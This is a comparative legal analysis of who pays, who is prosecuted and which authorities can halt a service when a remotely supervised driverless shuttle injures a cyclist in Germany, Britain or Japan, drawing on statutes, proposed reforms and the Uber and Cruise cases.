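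The 2021 Act closed a gap that would have affected many shuttles. Strict liability does not normally apply to vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground, but the victim can at least claim against the driver. As the government pointed out in the Deutscher Bundestag paper, a slow driverless vehicle would have had neither a liable driver nor a liable keeper. The exemption therefore no longer applies to driverless vehicles in autonomous operation. Otherwise, somebody injured in Germany by a vehicle like the 12 km/h carts in Eiheiji would have had to prove fault.

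The keeper's strict liability is limited to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage, twice the limits for an ordinary vehicle. The government kept the limits that already applied to Level 3 vehicles because it did not expect driverless operation to cause greater damage.

If the claims exceed the limit, everyone's compensation shrinks in proportion. For example, if several pedestrians had injury claims totalling €12.5 million, each would receive 80% of their claim. For commercial passenger services, the limit rises by €600,000 for each passenger beyond the eighth who is killed or hurt. A crash that injured 14 passengers would raise the limit to €13.6 million.

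These limits apply to each event. If a faulty update caused three shuttles to crash in different parts of a city, a court would presumably treat the crashes as three events, each with its own limit.

The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. The usual statutory minimum cover for injuries is €7.5 million per accident, which is lower than the keeper's maximum strict liability. A keeper with only minimum cover might therefore have to pay part of a very large claim. This should rarely matter, since many German motor policies provide far more than the minimum.

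The lorry's keeper may have to contribute too. German courts generally treat a vehicle that has broken down on the road as still being in operation, so the cyclist may have a strict liability claim against both keepers. Under section 17, the keepers divide the cost mainly according to how far each vehicle caused the accident. The lorry's keeper would pay a larger share if the lorry had been left on a blind bend without a warning triangle than if it had broken down on a straight road with its hazard lights on.

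### When the German supervisor is liable

An ordinary driver in Germany is liable under section 18 of the Road Traffic Act unless they prove they were not at fault. This presumption of fault also applies to a Level 3 driver, because the person who switches on the system still counts as the driver under the Act. It does not apply to a technical supervisor because, in the government's view, a vehicle in autonomous operation has no driver.

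The cyclist can still sue the supervisor for negligence under the general rules of the Civil Code, but would have to prove that the supervisor breached a duty, was at fault and thereby caused the injury.

It makes sense not to extend the presumption to supervisors. A driver has been watching the road and can explain why they did or did not brake. A supervisor may have first seen the street when the shuttle sent a request for help, and only through its cameras. To show they were not at fault, they would need records that the keeper holds. Extending the presumption would also do little for the cyclist, who can already claim from the keeper without proving fault.

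The presumption does apply to anyone who takes over the driving, because that person is then the driver. This includes a remote driver and a helper who drives a defective shuttle back to the depot.

There are a few situations in which it is worth proving that the supervisor was negligent:

- **The losses exceed the limit.** The €10 million limit applies only to strict liability. Liability for negligence under the Civil Code has no such limit.
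- **The damaged property was cargo.** The keeper is not strictly liable for goods the vehicle is carrying, except for things that passengers have on or with them.
- **The injured person was working on the vehicle's operation.** If the shuttle ran over a helper who had come to recover it, the helper could not rely on the keeper's strict liability. The helper would normally have workplace accident insurance instead.

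Even then, the supervisor will rarely pay personally. The government explained that a keeper who delegates the supervisor's tasks will normally be liable for the supervisor's fault. Parliament also amended the compulsory insurance law, so the keeper's policy must cover the supervisor's liability. An insurer normally cannot recover its payment from someone insured under the same policy unless, for example, that person caused the damage deliberately.

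### Recovering the money from a German manufacturer

If the supervisor's approval was reasonable and the shuttle should have detected the cyclist, the keeper's insurer will want the manufacturer to pay. The cyclist can also sue the manufacturer directly, but has little reason to do so while the keeper's insurer is paying.

The law governing such claims will change on 9 December 2026, when Germany's new product liability rules start to apply (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). That is also the EU's deadline for putting Directive 2024/2853 into national law. The Bundestag scheduled a vote on the new law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week, as the coalition parties announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

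The change will reach existing fleets slowly. According to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the bill's new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A shuttle bought in 2025 generally stays under the old law. A keeper that adds new vehicles next year could have vehicles under both laws in one depot. A major software change to an old shuttle might bring it under the new law, because the directive can treat a substantially modified product as a new one.

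The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill that the Bundestag debated, expressly made software a product. This includes AI systems and cloud software, according to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the medical technology association BVMed. The change matters little for driving software built into a shuttle, because a shuttle with faulty software was already a faulty product. It matters more for software that a control room buys separately. If such a program showed the supervisor pictures from the wrong shuttle, its developer could now be liable as a manufacturer.

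The new rules on evidence may be the most important change for an insurer. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the accident, if the claimant shows that this is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons.

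Germany's chambers of commerce argued in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the bill's disclosure rules conflicted with basic principles of German civil procedure and did too little to protect trade secrets. The industry federation BDI objected to the removal of liability limits, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2026). The old law limits a manufacturer's liability to €85 million for all personal injuries from the same defect. Claims from a single shuttle accident will not come close to that limit, but claims from a defect in thousands of vehicles could.

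The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, because a competitor could learn a lot from a driving system's code and test results. But without access to any of this material, a claimant would have almost no chance of proving why the shuttle failed to detect a cyclist. Letting an independent expert examine it under a duty of confidentiality would protect both sides better than withholding it.

The directive protects only individuals, so the keeper cannot use it to claim for its damaged shuttle or for a week of cancelled services, and has to rely on its contract with the manufacturer. But anyone who has taken over an injured person's rights, such as an insurer, can bring that person's claim under the directive.

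### Britain makes the insurer liable

Britain dealt with insurance before supervision. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is directly liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured cyclist has to show only that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, not whether the software, the operator or a remote assistant was at fault.

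This already matters for the first pilots, because their vehicles must be listed as self-driving under the 2018 Act. If a public body is exempt from insuring its vehicle, it is liable as the owner. The Act does not give the same direct claim against an insurer when a vehicle is simply uninsured. In 2022, the Law Commissions recommended that the government close this gap.

There is no limit on compensation for injuries. The insurer's liability for property damage is limited to the amount of compulsory cover, currently £1.2 million per accident. The insurer is not liable for damage to the automated vehicle or to goods it carries for payment.

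The Act contains a few exceptions:

- The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame.
- It owes nothing to a person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the vehicle start driving itself when this was not appropriate.
- The policy can exclude or limit claims by an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew or should have known was safety-critical.

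The software exception does not affect the cyclist. The insurer must pay the cyclist in full and can then try to recover the money from the insured person responsible.

Once the insurer and the cyclist have settled the amount, anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist is liable to the insurer instead. The insurer normally has two years to bring this claim. It could pursue the self-driving entity, the operator, the vehicle's manufacturer or the lorry driver, but it needs a legal ground against each. The 2018 Act does not make a software developer liable just because its vehicle was involved.

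The insurer would probably have to prove negligence to recover money from the operator, for example by showing that the remote assistant suggested a path without checking for oncoming traffic. It could also rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987 when claiming against a manufacturer, because the Act makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Few people thought of software as a product in its own right when the Act was passed, and it is uncertain whether it covers software that a company supplies separately. The new EU directive does not apply in Britain. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability in 2025.

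A motor insurer can recover from a self-driving entity only what that entity can pay. If the Department for Transport accepts insurance as proof that the entity is financially sound, as its call for evidence suggested, it will also have to decide what the insurance must cover. A policy that covers recalls but not motor insurers' claims would do little to help those insurers recover their money.

Different companies may own a driverless car, run its journeys and maintain its software. Someone has to buy the motor insurance, and the insurer needs to know whose mistakes it covers. In Germany, the keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. Britain could require the operator's policy to cover remote assistants, so that an insurer would not pay an injured cyclist and then sue the assistant.

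If a remote driver steers the shuttle past the lorry, the shuttle is not driving itself, so the insurer's special liability does not apply. The cyclist then has to prove that the remote driver was negligent, as after an ordinary crash. The cyclist may not know who was driving, so the insurer would have to find out before either of them knew which rules applied.

### Japan and the person who runs the vehicle

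Japanese law does not clearly allow a supervisor to approve the shuttle's manoeuvre. This makes little difference to liability for the cyclist's injuries, because Article 3 of the Automobile Liability Security Act makes the person who runs a vehicle for their own benefit liable for resulting injuries and deaths. To identify that person, courts look at who controls the vehicle's operation and who benefits from it.

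The permit holder will usually meet this test. But if a town owns the buses, a bus company holds the permit and another company supplies the supervisors, more than one of them might be liable.

The person who runs the vehicle escapes liability only by proving all of the following:

1. They and the driver took due care in running the vehicle.
2. The injured person or an outsider was at fault.
3. The vehicle had no defect in its structure or function.

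The third point makes it very hard for an operator to escape liability after a software error. In Eiheiji, a cart hit the pedal of a parked bicycle that its camera had failed to recognise. If it had hit somebody's leg, the operator would have struggled to prove that the cart had no defect. The first point is hard to apply because a driverless vehicle has no driver whose care a court could examine. A court would presumably look at how the operator trained its supervisors and how they behaved.

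Compulsory insurance pays up to ¥1.2 million for an injury, ¥30 million for a death and ¥40 million for a disability that requires constant care. A cyclist who needs care for life could easily lose several times that. The operator owes the rest, and most operators have voluntary insurance to cover it.

Article 3 does not cover damage to the bicycle. To claim for that, the cyclist would have to prove negligence under the Civil Code or a defect under the Product Liability Act, which may be harder than claiming for an injury.

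Whoever pays can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but must prove that the vehicle was defective. Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers physical goods. Faulty driving software can make the whole vehicle defective, but a company that supplies only the software may fall outside the Act. An insurer with a claim for a few million yen may decide it is cheaper not to hire experts to examine the driving system.

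In 2018, a transport ministry study group recommended keeping this arrangement for vehicles up to Level 4 because it compensates victims quickly. The group also wanted insurers and manufacturers to cooperate so that claims against manufacturers would work in practice. The Digital Agency group that heard Harada and Matsunaga in April 2024 reported the following month. It emphasized clearer safety standards and accident investigation, and did not replace the liability of the person who runs the vehicle.

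That order seems sensible, because changing who pays the cyclist would achieve little if nobody could establish why the shuttle failed to stop. Until the planned accident investigation system exists, operators and their insurers will probably pay some costs that manufacturers should bear.

### A late answer, a bad picture and a lost link

In the first version of the accident, the supervisor looked at good images and approved promptly. Other versions change who should ultimately pay, but hardly affect the cyclist's first claim.

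**The supervisor answers late.** Suppose the shuttle sends its request at 10:00 with a still image of an empty lane. The supervisor is busy with another shuttle and approves at 10:04 without asking for a new image. By then, the cyclist is coming round the bend.

The supervisor mistakenly relied on an old picture, so the delay was not the only cause of the collision. In Germany, this mistake could well be a negligent breach of the duty to assess the manoeuvre. The keeper may share the blame if it gave one person too many vehicles to supervise, and the manufacturer may share it if the software let anyone approve a manoeuvre from a four-minute-old image. The shuttle should also have detected the cyclist itself before pulling out.

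In Britain, the insurer would probably look first at the self-driving entity, because remote assistance is not supposed to be safety critical. In Japan, the operator pays and would struggle to prove that it took due care.

A supervisor's late answer can also cause a crash, even if the supervisor approves nothing. If a cyclist falls while swerving round the shuttle as it waits in the lane, the German keeper is probably still liable, because the shuttle is in operation. A British court would have to decide whether the shuttle was driving itself and had caused the fall. The cyclist's own carelessness might reduce the compensation in all three countries.

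**The data are misleading.** Suppose the shuttle's software mistakes the cyclist for a road sign and so labels the opposite lane as clear. The lorry hides the cyclist from the supervisor's camera view.

A supervisor who took reasonable care in judging what the screen showed was probably not negligent, and in Germany was obliged to approve. The keeper's insurer would then have a strong case against the manufacturer. The outcome would be different if the picture had obviously frozen, because a careful supervisor would notice that nothing in the street was moving and refuse.

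In Britain, the insurer pays the cyclist and has to prove negligence or a defect to recover the money. In Japan, the error prevents the operator from proving that the vehicle was free of defects and also supports a claim against the manufacturer.

If the connection breaks after the supervisor has approved the manoeuvre and while the shuttle is beside the lorry, German law requires the shuttle to bring itself to the minimal-risk state. If it stops in the opposite lane and the cyclist rides into it, its choice of stopping place may have been defective, because completing the manoeuvre and stopping beyond the lorry would probably have been safer.

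The supervisor could do nothing without a connection. A force majeure defence is unlikely to succeed for the keeper, because network failures are common enough that the Act requires the vehicle to handle them. The keeper might try to recover money from the mobile network company, but telecommunications contracts often limit such claims.

Liability is harder to settle when someone deliberately attacks the link. A German keeper has a better argument for force majeure if the attack was extraordinary, though the Act also requires protection against intruders. In Britain, the insurer must pay if the shuttle was still driving itself. The Japanese study group compared a hacked car to a stolen one. It thought the government's compensation scheme for victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers should pay if the person who runs the vehicle had kept its security up to date.

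### Proving what happened

German law requires the keeper to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, an accident or near miss happens, the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, or the operation is disrupted. The approval and the collision would both trigger storage. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act lists 13 types of data, several of which would help to reconstruct the accident:

| Question about the accident | Data that the keeper must store |
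|---|---|
| Was the shuttle driving itself? | Times when the autonomous driving function was on or off |
| When did the supervisor approve? | Number and times of manoeuvre approvals |
| What did the control centre send? | Commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside |
| Was the link slow? | Delay and available bandwidth |
| Did the shuttle try to avoid the cyclist? | Speed, acceleration, and which safety systems were active and what triggered them |
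| Was the software up to date? | Software version and system monitoring data |
| What did the supervisor see? | No item that expressly covers it |

The last row shows a serious gap. The list covers what the control centre sent to the vehicle, but does not expressly include the images and warnings the vehicle sent to the supervisor, when the supervisor opened the request, or how many other vehicles were waiting. System monitoring data may include some of this, but a law that bases an approval on the data shown to a person should require someone to keep those data.

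Anyone who needs the stored data to pursue, settle or defend a claim can demand it from the keeper, provided the vehicle was involved in the accident. The cyclist does not have to sue first. The lorry's insurer could also request the data, and apparently a supervisor who is being sued could too, since the right extends to defending claims. Recipients may use the data only for that purpose and must delete it once they no longer need it, at the latest when the time limit for the claims expires.

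This right is valuable because the keeper is also the party the cyclist is suing. Section 1g gives the cyclist access to the keeper's data, but not to the manufacturer's source code or test results. The new product liability rules may help the cyclist obtain those. Section 1g doesn't set a minimum time for the keeper to store the data, so a claimant should ask for it soon after the accident.

Japan preserves largely different evidence, including control centre recordings that show what the supervisor could see and hear. The vehicle must also record the state of its automated system. Unlike in Germany, an injured person has no special right to these records. A lawyer can request them through the bar association, and a court can order the operator to preserve or produce them. This takes longer, and the storage period for the centre's recordings may run out in the meantime.

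A British cyclist needs less evidence at first, because the insurer must pay regardless of who was at fault. The main issue is whether the vehicle was driving itself, which its records should show. The insurer needs much more evidence to recover the money. The 2024 Act lets ministers require self-driving entities to collect and share data, but they have not yet made the detailed rules. Until they do, an insurer that cannot get data by agreement may have to ask a court to order disclosure.

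The Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that self-driving entities store relevant data for 39 months. An injured adult normally has three years to sue, so the data would be kept for three months after that deadline in case a claim was made at the last minute. They also recommended a duty to share data with insurers who needed it to decide claims fairly. Both proposals would fit the 2018 Act well, because an insurer's right of recovery under the Act depends on finding out who caused the accident.

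The best record for the cyclist case would combine the German and Japanese approaches, with the vehicle's own data and a recording of the supervisor's screen timestamped by a common clock. Without that clock, a three-second difference between the two records could make a careful approval look reckless.

### Is it fair to blame the supervisor?

A log that shows a named person clicking "approve" just before a collision is easier to understand than a fault among millions of calculations in the driving software. The person nearest to an automated system may therefore be blamed for behaviour they had little control over. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

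German supervisors are exposed to this risk. The vehicle determines when to request help, which manoeuvre to propose and which data to send, and the keeper decides how many vehicles the supervisor looks after. If the data show no danger, the supervisor must approve the manoeuvre and may not refuse it merely as a precaution. After several hundred correct proposals, most people would also begin to trust the next one too much.

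The German law handles the problem fairly well for compensation, though. The cyclist doesn't have to accuse the supervisor, because the keeper pays without proof of fault and the insurance covers the supervisor's mistakes. German employment law also limits what an employer can recover from an employee. The employee normally owes nothing for slight negligence, shares the loss with the employer for ordinary negligence, and usually owes most or all of it only for gross negligence or intent.

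British employees have weaker legal protection. In 1957, the House of Lords allowed an employer, whose insurers were behind the claim, to recover damages from a lorry driver who had injured his father, a colleague. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. A remote assistant's protection would therefore depend partly on insurers keeping to that agreement. In Japan, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that an employer could recover only a quarter of its loss from an employee who had caused a crash, based on what was fair in the circumstances.

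Exempting supervisors from all liability would go too far. Suppose the log shows that a supervisor approved 40 manoeuvres in a row, each within a second of opening the request. The system may have encouraged this habit, but the supervisor was no longer doing the job. The law needs a way to distinguish that person from one who studied a misleading image for 20 seconds and made a reasonable decision.

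A court could do this by judging the supervisor on what the screen showed and the time available, and by examining the keeper's staffing and the software's design before deciding who was careless. The fast approvals would then also count against a keeper that had the same log and did not act on it. This requires evidence of what the supervisor saw, so the gap in the German list could hurt a careful supervisor more than it hurts the cyclist.

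Insurance and employment law protect supervisors from most of the financial consequences of a mistake, but not from prosecution.

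## Offences, penalties and official powers to stop a service

In Germany, a technical supervisor who ignores a vehicle's signal to deactivate it faces no fine under the rules on driverless vehicles, but may face a criminal trial if somebody is hurt. Britain's new penalties are aimed mainly at companies, though most are not yet in force. In Japan, the operator can lose its permit if a supervisor breaks the law.

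### Germany's small fines

Section 17 of the AFGBV, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, lists the breaches that can lead to a fine. A person can commit them deliberately or negligently:

- running a driverless vehicle without an operating permit, outside an approved operating area or during a suspension
- withholding documents or information that the KBA has requested for its checks, or supplying them late or incorrectly
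- failing, as the manufacturer, to give the keeper the operating manual and safety documents
- activating a driving function in an existing vehicle without the necessary approval.

Section 24 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, sets a maximum fine of €2,000. By comparison, driving a car with a blood alcohol level of 0.5 per mille carries a fine of up to €3,000. Under Germany's general law on regulatory offences, negligence normally halves the maximum, but the authority can exceed the limit to take away any profit from the offence. The authority usually has six months to act.

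The list does not cover a supervisor who fails to deactivate a vehicle or who restarts a shuttle without investigating why it stopped, or a keeper who skips the daily brake check. This is partly because Section 24 allows these fines only for breaches of a regulation that expressly refers to it, and the duty to deactivate is in the Act itself. The transport ministry could close the gap by using its power under the Act to make detailed rules on deactivation, with the Bundesrat's consent, and attaching a fine to them.

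Some breaches of directly applicable EU rules carry fines of up to €500,000 under the same section. A manufacturer that relies on EU type approval may therefore risk a much larger fine than one with a German operating permit.

### When somebody is hurt or killed

Under the German Criminal Code, negligent injury carries a fine or up to three years in prison, and negligent homicide carries a fine or up to five years. These offences apply to everyone, so a prosecutor could charge a supervisor, a programmer or the manager who wrote the shift plan.

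If the supervisor approved a dangerous manoeuvre, the prosecutor must prove that the supervisor was careless and that this caused a foreseeable injury. If the supervisor did nothing, the prosecutor must also prove a legal duty to prevent the harm. That duty is fairly clear when the vehicle has signalled that it needs deactivation, but much less clear when it has given no signal, as with the flooded underpass.

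Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a supervisor reacts 20 seconds late to a deactivation signal and the shuttle hits a pedestrian. German courts generally require near certainty that the proper action would have prevented the injury. Deactivation only makes the shuttle head for a safe place to stop, so it might have hit the pedestrian even if the supervisor had reacted on time. The prosecutor would need the vehicle's data, and probably a crash reconstruction, to prove otherwise.

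German criminal law does not apply to companies, but a company can be fined up to €5 million if a manager's negligent crime breached the company's duties, or up to €10 million if the manager acted deliberately. Such a case would be plausible if a manager had put one supervisor in charge of 60 shuttles despite repeated warnings about unanswered requests, but harder to bring if the only identifiable mistake was the supervisor's.

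A helper who manually drives a defective shuttle back to the depot without the right licence risks up to a year in prison, even if there is no accident. So does a keeper who knowingly orders or allows it.

### Taking a German fleet off the road

Revocation is a far greater threat to a German service than a €2,000 fine. Two authorities can stop it, and they control different things.

The KBA controls the vehicle's operating permit. One permit can cover a whole series of vehicles, so revoking it can stop the same model in every town that uses it. The KBA must revoke the permit if:

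- somebody has altered the vehicle without approval and it no longer meets the permit's conditions
- the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, or has given false information, falsified test results or withheld important data
- the vehicles no longer meet the technical requirements
- their operation could impair the safety and flow of traffic, or a danger to life or limb cannot be ruled out.

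Read literally, the last ground would apply to every vehicle, because nobody can rule out every danger from a moving bus. The KBA presumably has to look for a danger beyond the ordinary risk of traffic, which is the test that the rules on operating areas expressly set.

If the KBA has good reason to believe that a ground for revocation exists, it can demand documents, call in a vehicle for inspection and suspend the permit until it knows more. Manufacturers must give it access to software and algorithms on request.

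These powers cover operating permits that the KBA has granted under the ordinance. For a vehicle with EU type approval, the authorities would have to use the EU procedures for unsafe vehicles.

The authority that approves the vehicle's operating area must revoke that approval when it learns that the keeper can no longer ensure deactivation or manoeuvre approval during operation. It must also do so if a vehicle drives itself outside the area, or if the keeper no longer has suitable staff and equipment.

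Suppose a village with two shuttles has one qualified supervisor, who resigns. The keeper no longer meets the staffing requirements, and on the wording of the ordinance the authority must revoke the approval. It may suspend the approval only for temporary problems with road infrastructure, such as missing road markings. In practice, an authority might accept a voluntary pause while the village found a replacement, but an express power to suspend approval during a staffing gap would be clearer.

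A revocation takes effect even if the keeper appeals, whichever authority made the decision. The keeper must stop the service during the appeal unless a court grants interim relief. This is sensible when a fleet may be dangerous, because an appeal can take years.

Under the Act, an objection does not delay the revocation or withdrawal of an approval, but this rule does not mention suspension. An objection normally delays a decision under German administrative procedure, so a keeper could argue that its vehicles may keep running while it contests a suspension. The authority can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement and giving reasons. It would be simpler to treat suspension and revocation alike, since authorities are most likely to use suspension when they suspect a danger but cannot yet prove it.

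### Britain's new crimes

The UK's 2024 Act makes it a crime to use a vehicle for a driverless journey, or to cause or permit someone else to do so, unless the vehicle has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone.

A company that sends out an unlicensed robotaxi is the obvious defendant. It is less clear whether a passenger who orders the ride "uses" the taxi or causes its use, but people have a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, the facts.

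A self-driving entity or operator also commits an offence under the Act if it gives the Secretary of State false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide required safety information. For example, an operator might report that its supervisors answer every request within a minute when a third of requests wait five minutes. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

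| Offence | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight | 2 years |
| The same, causing serious injury | 5 years |
| The same, causing death | Life |
| Failing to comply with an information or interview notice | 2 years |
| Giving false safety information or withholding it | 5 years |
| The same, where the information would have revealed a higher risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone | 14 years |

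Since a company cannot go to prison, the Act also makes some individuals liable. Regulations can require the company to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits an information offence, that person commits it too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A senior manager is liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

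The Act has no comparable offence for a remote assistant who gives careless advice. English law also has no general crime of negligently injuring somebody. If a remote assistant's bad advice led to a cyclist breaking a hip, a prosecutor would find it much harder to identify a charge than in Germany. If the cyclist died, the assistant could be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, but that requires an exceptionally serious failure. The company could face prosecution for corporate manslaughter or under health and safety law.

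The regulator can still require the assistant to attend an interview. A named employee commits an offence if they refuse to attend or answer without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly give a misleading answer. In return, prosecutors generally cannot use what the employee said against them, except in a case about false information or obstruction. This protection would generally cover an assistant's admission that they approved a route too quickly.

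### Notices, fines and suspensions

For ordinary failures, the Act lets the Secretary of State impose civil sanctions on companies. A compliance notice orders a company to correct a problem, such as software that makes vehicles stop on pedestrian crossings. A redress notice orders it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users. A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine, which can grow daily while a breach continues. Ministers must set the maximum fine in regulations and can link it to turnover.

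The self-driving entity can receive any of these notices when its vehicle commits a traffic infraction, even if the entity has broken no other rule. This partly makes up for the user-in-charge's immunity, because the entity can be held responsible instead. The entity cannot receive a notice for an infraction caused solely by the operator's breach of the licensing rules. If a shuttle blocks a junction because of both a software fault and a slow operator, the entity can still be penalised. The regulator can also penalise the operator for breaking its own requirements.

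The Secretary of State can also change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. A single infraction is legally sufficient grounds, although a good regulator would be unlikely to suspend a whole fleet's authorisation because one car stopped on double yellow lines. They can suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspected infraction. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so a single notice could stop thousands of cars from driving themselves.

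The suspension takes effect when the company receives the notice, and the Act defines receipt as the moment someone acting for the company could first view it. From then on, a driverless journey has no authorised feature, and the operator risks committing the offence of using a vehicle without a driver. The notice can set a later time, which would allow passengers to get off. Operators will need somebody to check for these notices at night.

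Police officers can signal to an individual automated vehicle as they would to a driver, in any way its equipment could reasonably be expected to recognise. Police and vehicle examiners will also be able to seize a driverless vehicle that causes danger or inconvenience, once ministers have made rules on storing and returning seized vehicles.

The Department for Transport expects the regulator to try advice, warnings and discussion first. If those fail, the regulator would choose a sanction based on the incident's severity and cause, whether it had happened before and the company's record. The Law Commissions recommended this approach because criminal cases can be slow, expensive and uncertain. It should also lead to faster repairs, because a compliance notice can require a software fix before a criminal case would reach trial.

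### Which British powers are in force

Only the Act's general provisions took effect when it became law in 2024. As the UK Parliament notes explain, the rest depends on commencement regulations. Ministers have brought in a few pieces:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Offences of tampering with a vehicle's self-driving equipment or software and of fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
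| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Civil sanctions for breaching those permits | Left out of the May commencement |
| Limits on the terms companies can use to market vehicles | In force from 7 January 2027 |
| The driverless-use and safety information offences, notices, fines and suspension of authorisations | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

The January date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, and the marketing date from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The gap in the permit scheme appears in Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

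The first passenger services could therefore start without the civil sanctions designed for them. The government still has some control, because a pilot also needs a vehicle special order and could lose the exemptions that make it legal. But removing those exemptions would be a drastic response to a fault such as a broken call button. A compliance notice would be more proportionate, and ministers should ideally make it available before passengers depend on these services.

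### Japan's permit and the police

An operator that runs a driverless service in Japan without a permit faces up to five years' imprisonment or a fine of up to ¥1 million. The Road Traffic Act also makes it an offence to neglect some duties after an accident. A supervisor who sees a shuttle knock down a cyclist and deliberately alerts nobody may therefore commit a crime, even if the shuttle's software caused the collision.

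Under Japan's Criminal Code, a supervisor whose carelessness at work kills or injures someone can face up to five years' imprisonment or a fine of up to ¥1 million. The tougher law on negligent driving, which carries a maximum of seven years' imprisonment, should not apply, because supervising is not driving. It would apply to a supervisor who took the remote controls and carelessly ran someone over.

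Ikeuchi explains that the public safety commission can instruct the operator to take necessary measures if the operator or its staff break the law in connection with the service. For example, it could order new training after a supervisor failed to send anyone to an accident. The commission can also suspend or revoke the permit for breaches of the Road Traffic Act or orders under it.

After certain accidents, the chief of the local police station can act faster by provisionally suspending the permit for up to 30 days, whether or not the operator withdraws its vehicles voluntarily. This gives the commission time to decide what to do next.

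Each permit covers a particular operation, so suspending one does not automatically stop other operators from using the same vehicle model. A local suspension is useful when an operator has trained its supervisors badly, but it is not enough when several services share a software defect. The transport ministry has to deal with such a defect through vehicle safety law.

### The person at the desk or the company

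The three systems differ most in how they treat an ordinary mistake by the person supervising the vehicle:

| | Germany | Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A supervisor's mistake that hurts nobody** | No specific fine for the supervisor | No specific offence for a remote assistant | Possible offence, depending on the duty |
| **A careless mistake that injures someone** | Possible prosecution of the supervisor | Mainly action against the company | Possible prosecution of the supervisor |
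| **Criminal conviction of the company for causing a death** | Not possible, though a large fine is | Possible | Not possible under the Criminal Code |
| **Stopping the service** | Action against the vehicle permit or operating area | Action against the vehicle authorisation or operator's licence | Action against the operator's permit |

The main reason to punish companies first is that they control most of what causes a supervisor's mistakes. A company can hire another supervisor, redesign a confusing screen or stop the software from sending approval requests based on old images. Those changes protect passengers on every later journey. Punishing the supervisor leaves the causes in place, so the next person on the shift may make the same mistake.

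A company can also treat a fine as a cost of doing business, especially when the maximum is €2,000, which may be less than a week's wages in a control room. A penalty linked to turnover or a threat to withdraw the vehicle's authorisation is harder to dismiss this way. But an authority may hesitate to stop a village's only bus service, so it needs penalties between a trivial fine and closure.

Individual punishment makes more sense for conduct the person freely chose, such as drinking on duty, deleting a log or deliberately ignoring an alarm, than for an honest misjudgement under pressure. Supervisors who fear prosecution for such misjudgements may keep quiet about near misses. Britain's planned accident inspectors, who would investigate causes without assigning blame, should make people more willing to talk.

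The British sanctions are untested, since no company yet holds an authorisation or operator's licence under the Act. In Japan, the Eiheiji service stopped for months after a cart hit a bicycle pedal, but this doesn't show that its permit was formally suspended, because an operator can stop a service itself. Two American cases offer better evidence of how such rules work in practice.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify her reliably, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while the car drove itself. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had not been watching the road. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

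The Vasquez case does not show that a remote supervisor would have been guilty, because Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and a remote supervisor does not. It is still an example of the moral crumple zone, because the company's design choices also contributed to the death.

Authorities focused on Cruise as a company after one of its robotaxis dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped running driverless cars nationwide. In 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

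The Cruise case supports Britain's emphasis on honest safety information, because a regulator cannot decide whether a fleet should keep running if the company hides what happened. It also suggests that suspension matters more than a fine to a large company. The $500,000 fine was small for Cruise, whose parent, General Motors, had been spending billions of dollars on the business, but Cruise could not carry passengers without its permits.

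Germany can already stop a fleet, but it could deal better with smaller failures. If a keeper's supervisors repeatedly ignored deactivation signals without causing an accident, the area authority could impose new conditions or, if it concluded that deactivation was no longer assured, revoke its approval. A substantial fine for the keeper would give the authority another option. The fine should depend on the keeper's staffing and training as well as the supervisor's response time, so that the keeper could not avoid it by dismissing the supervisor who was on duty.
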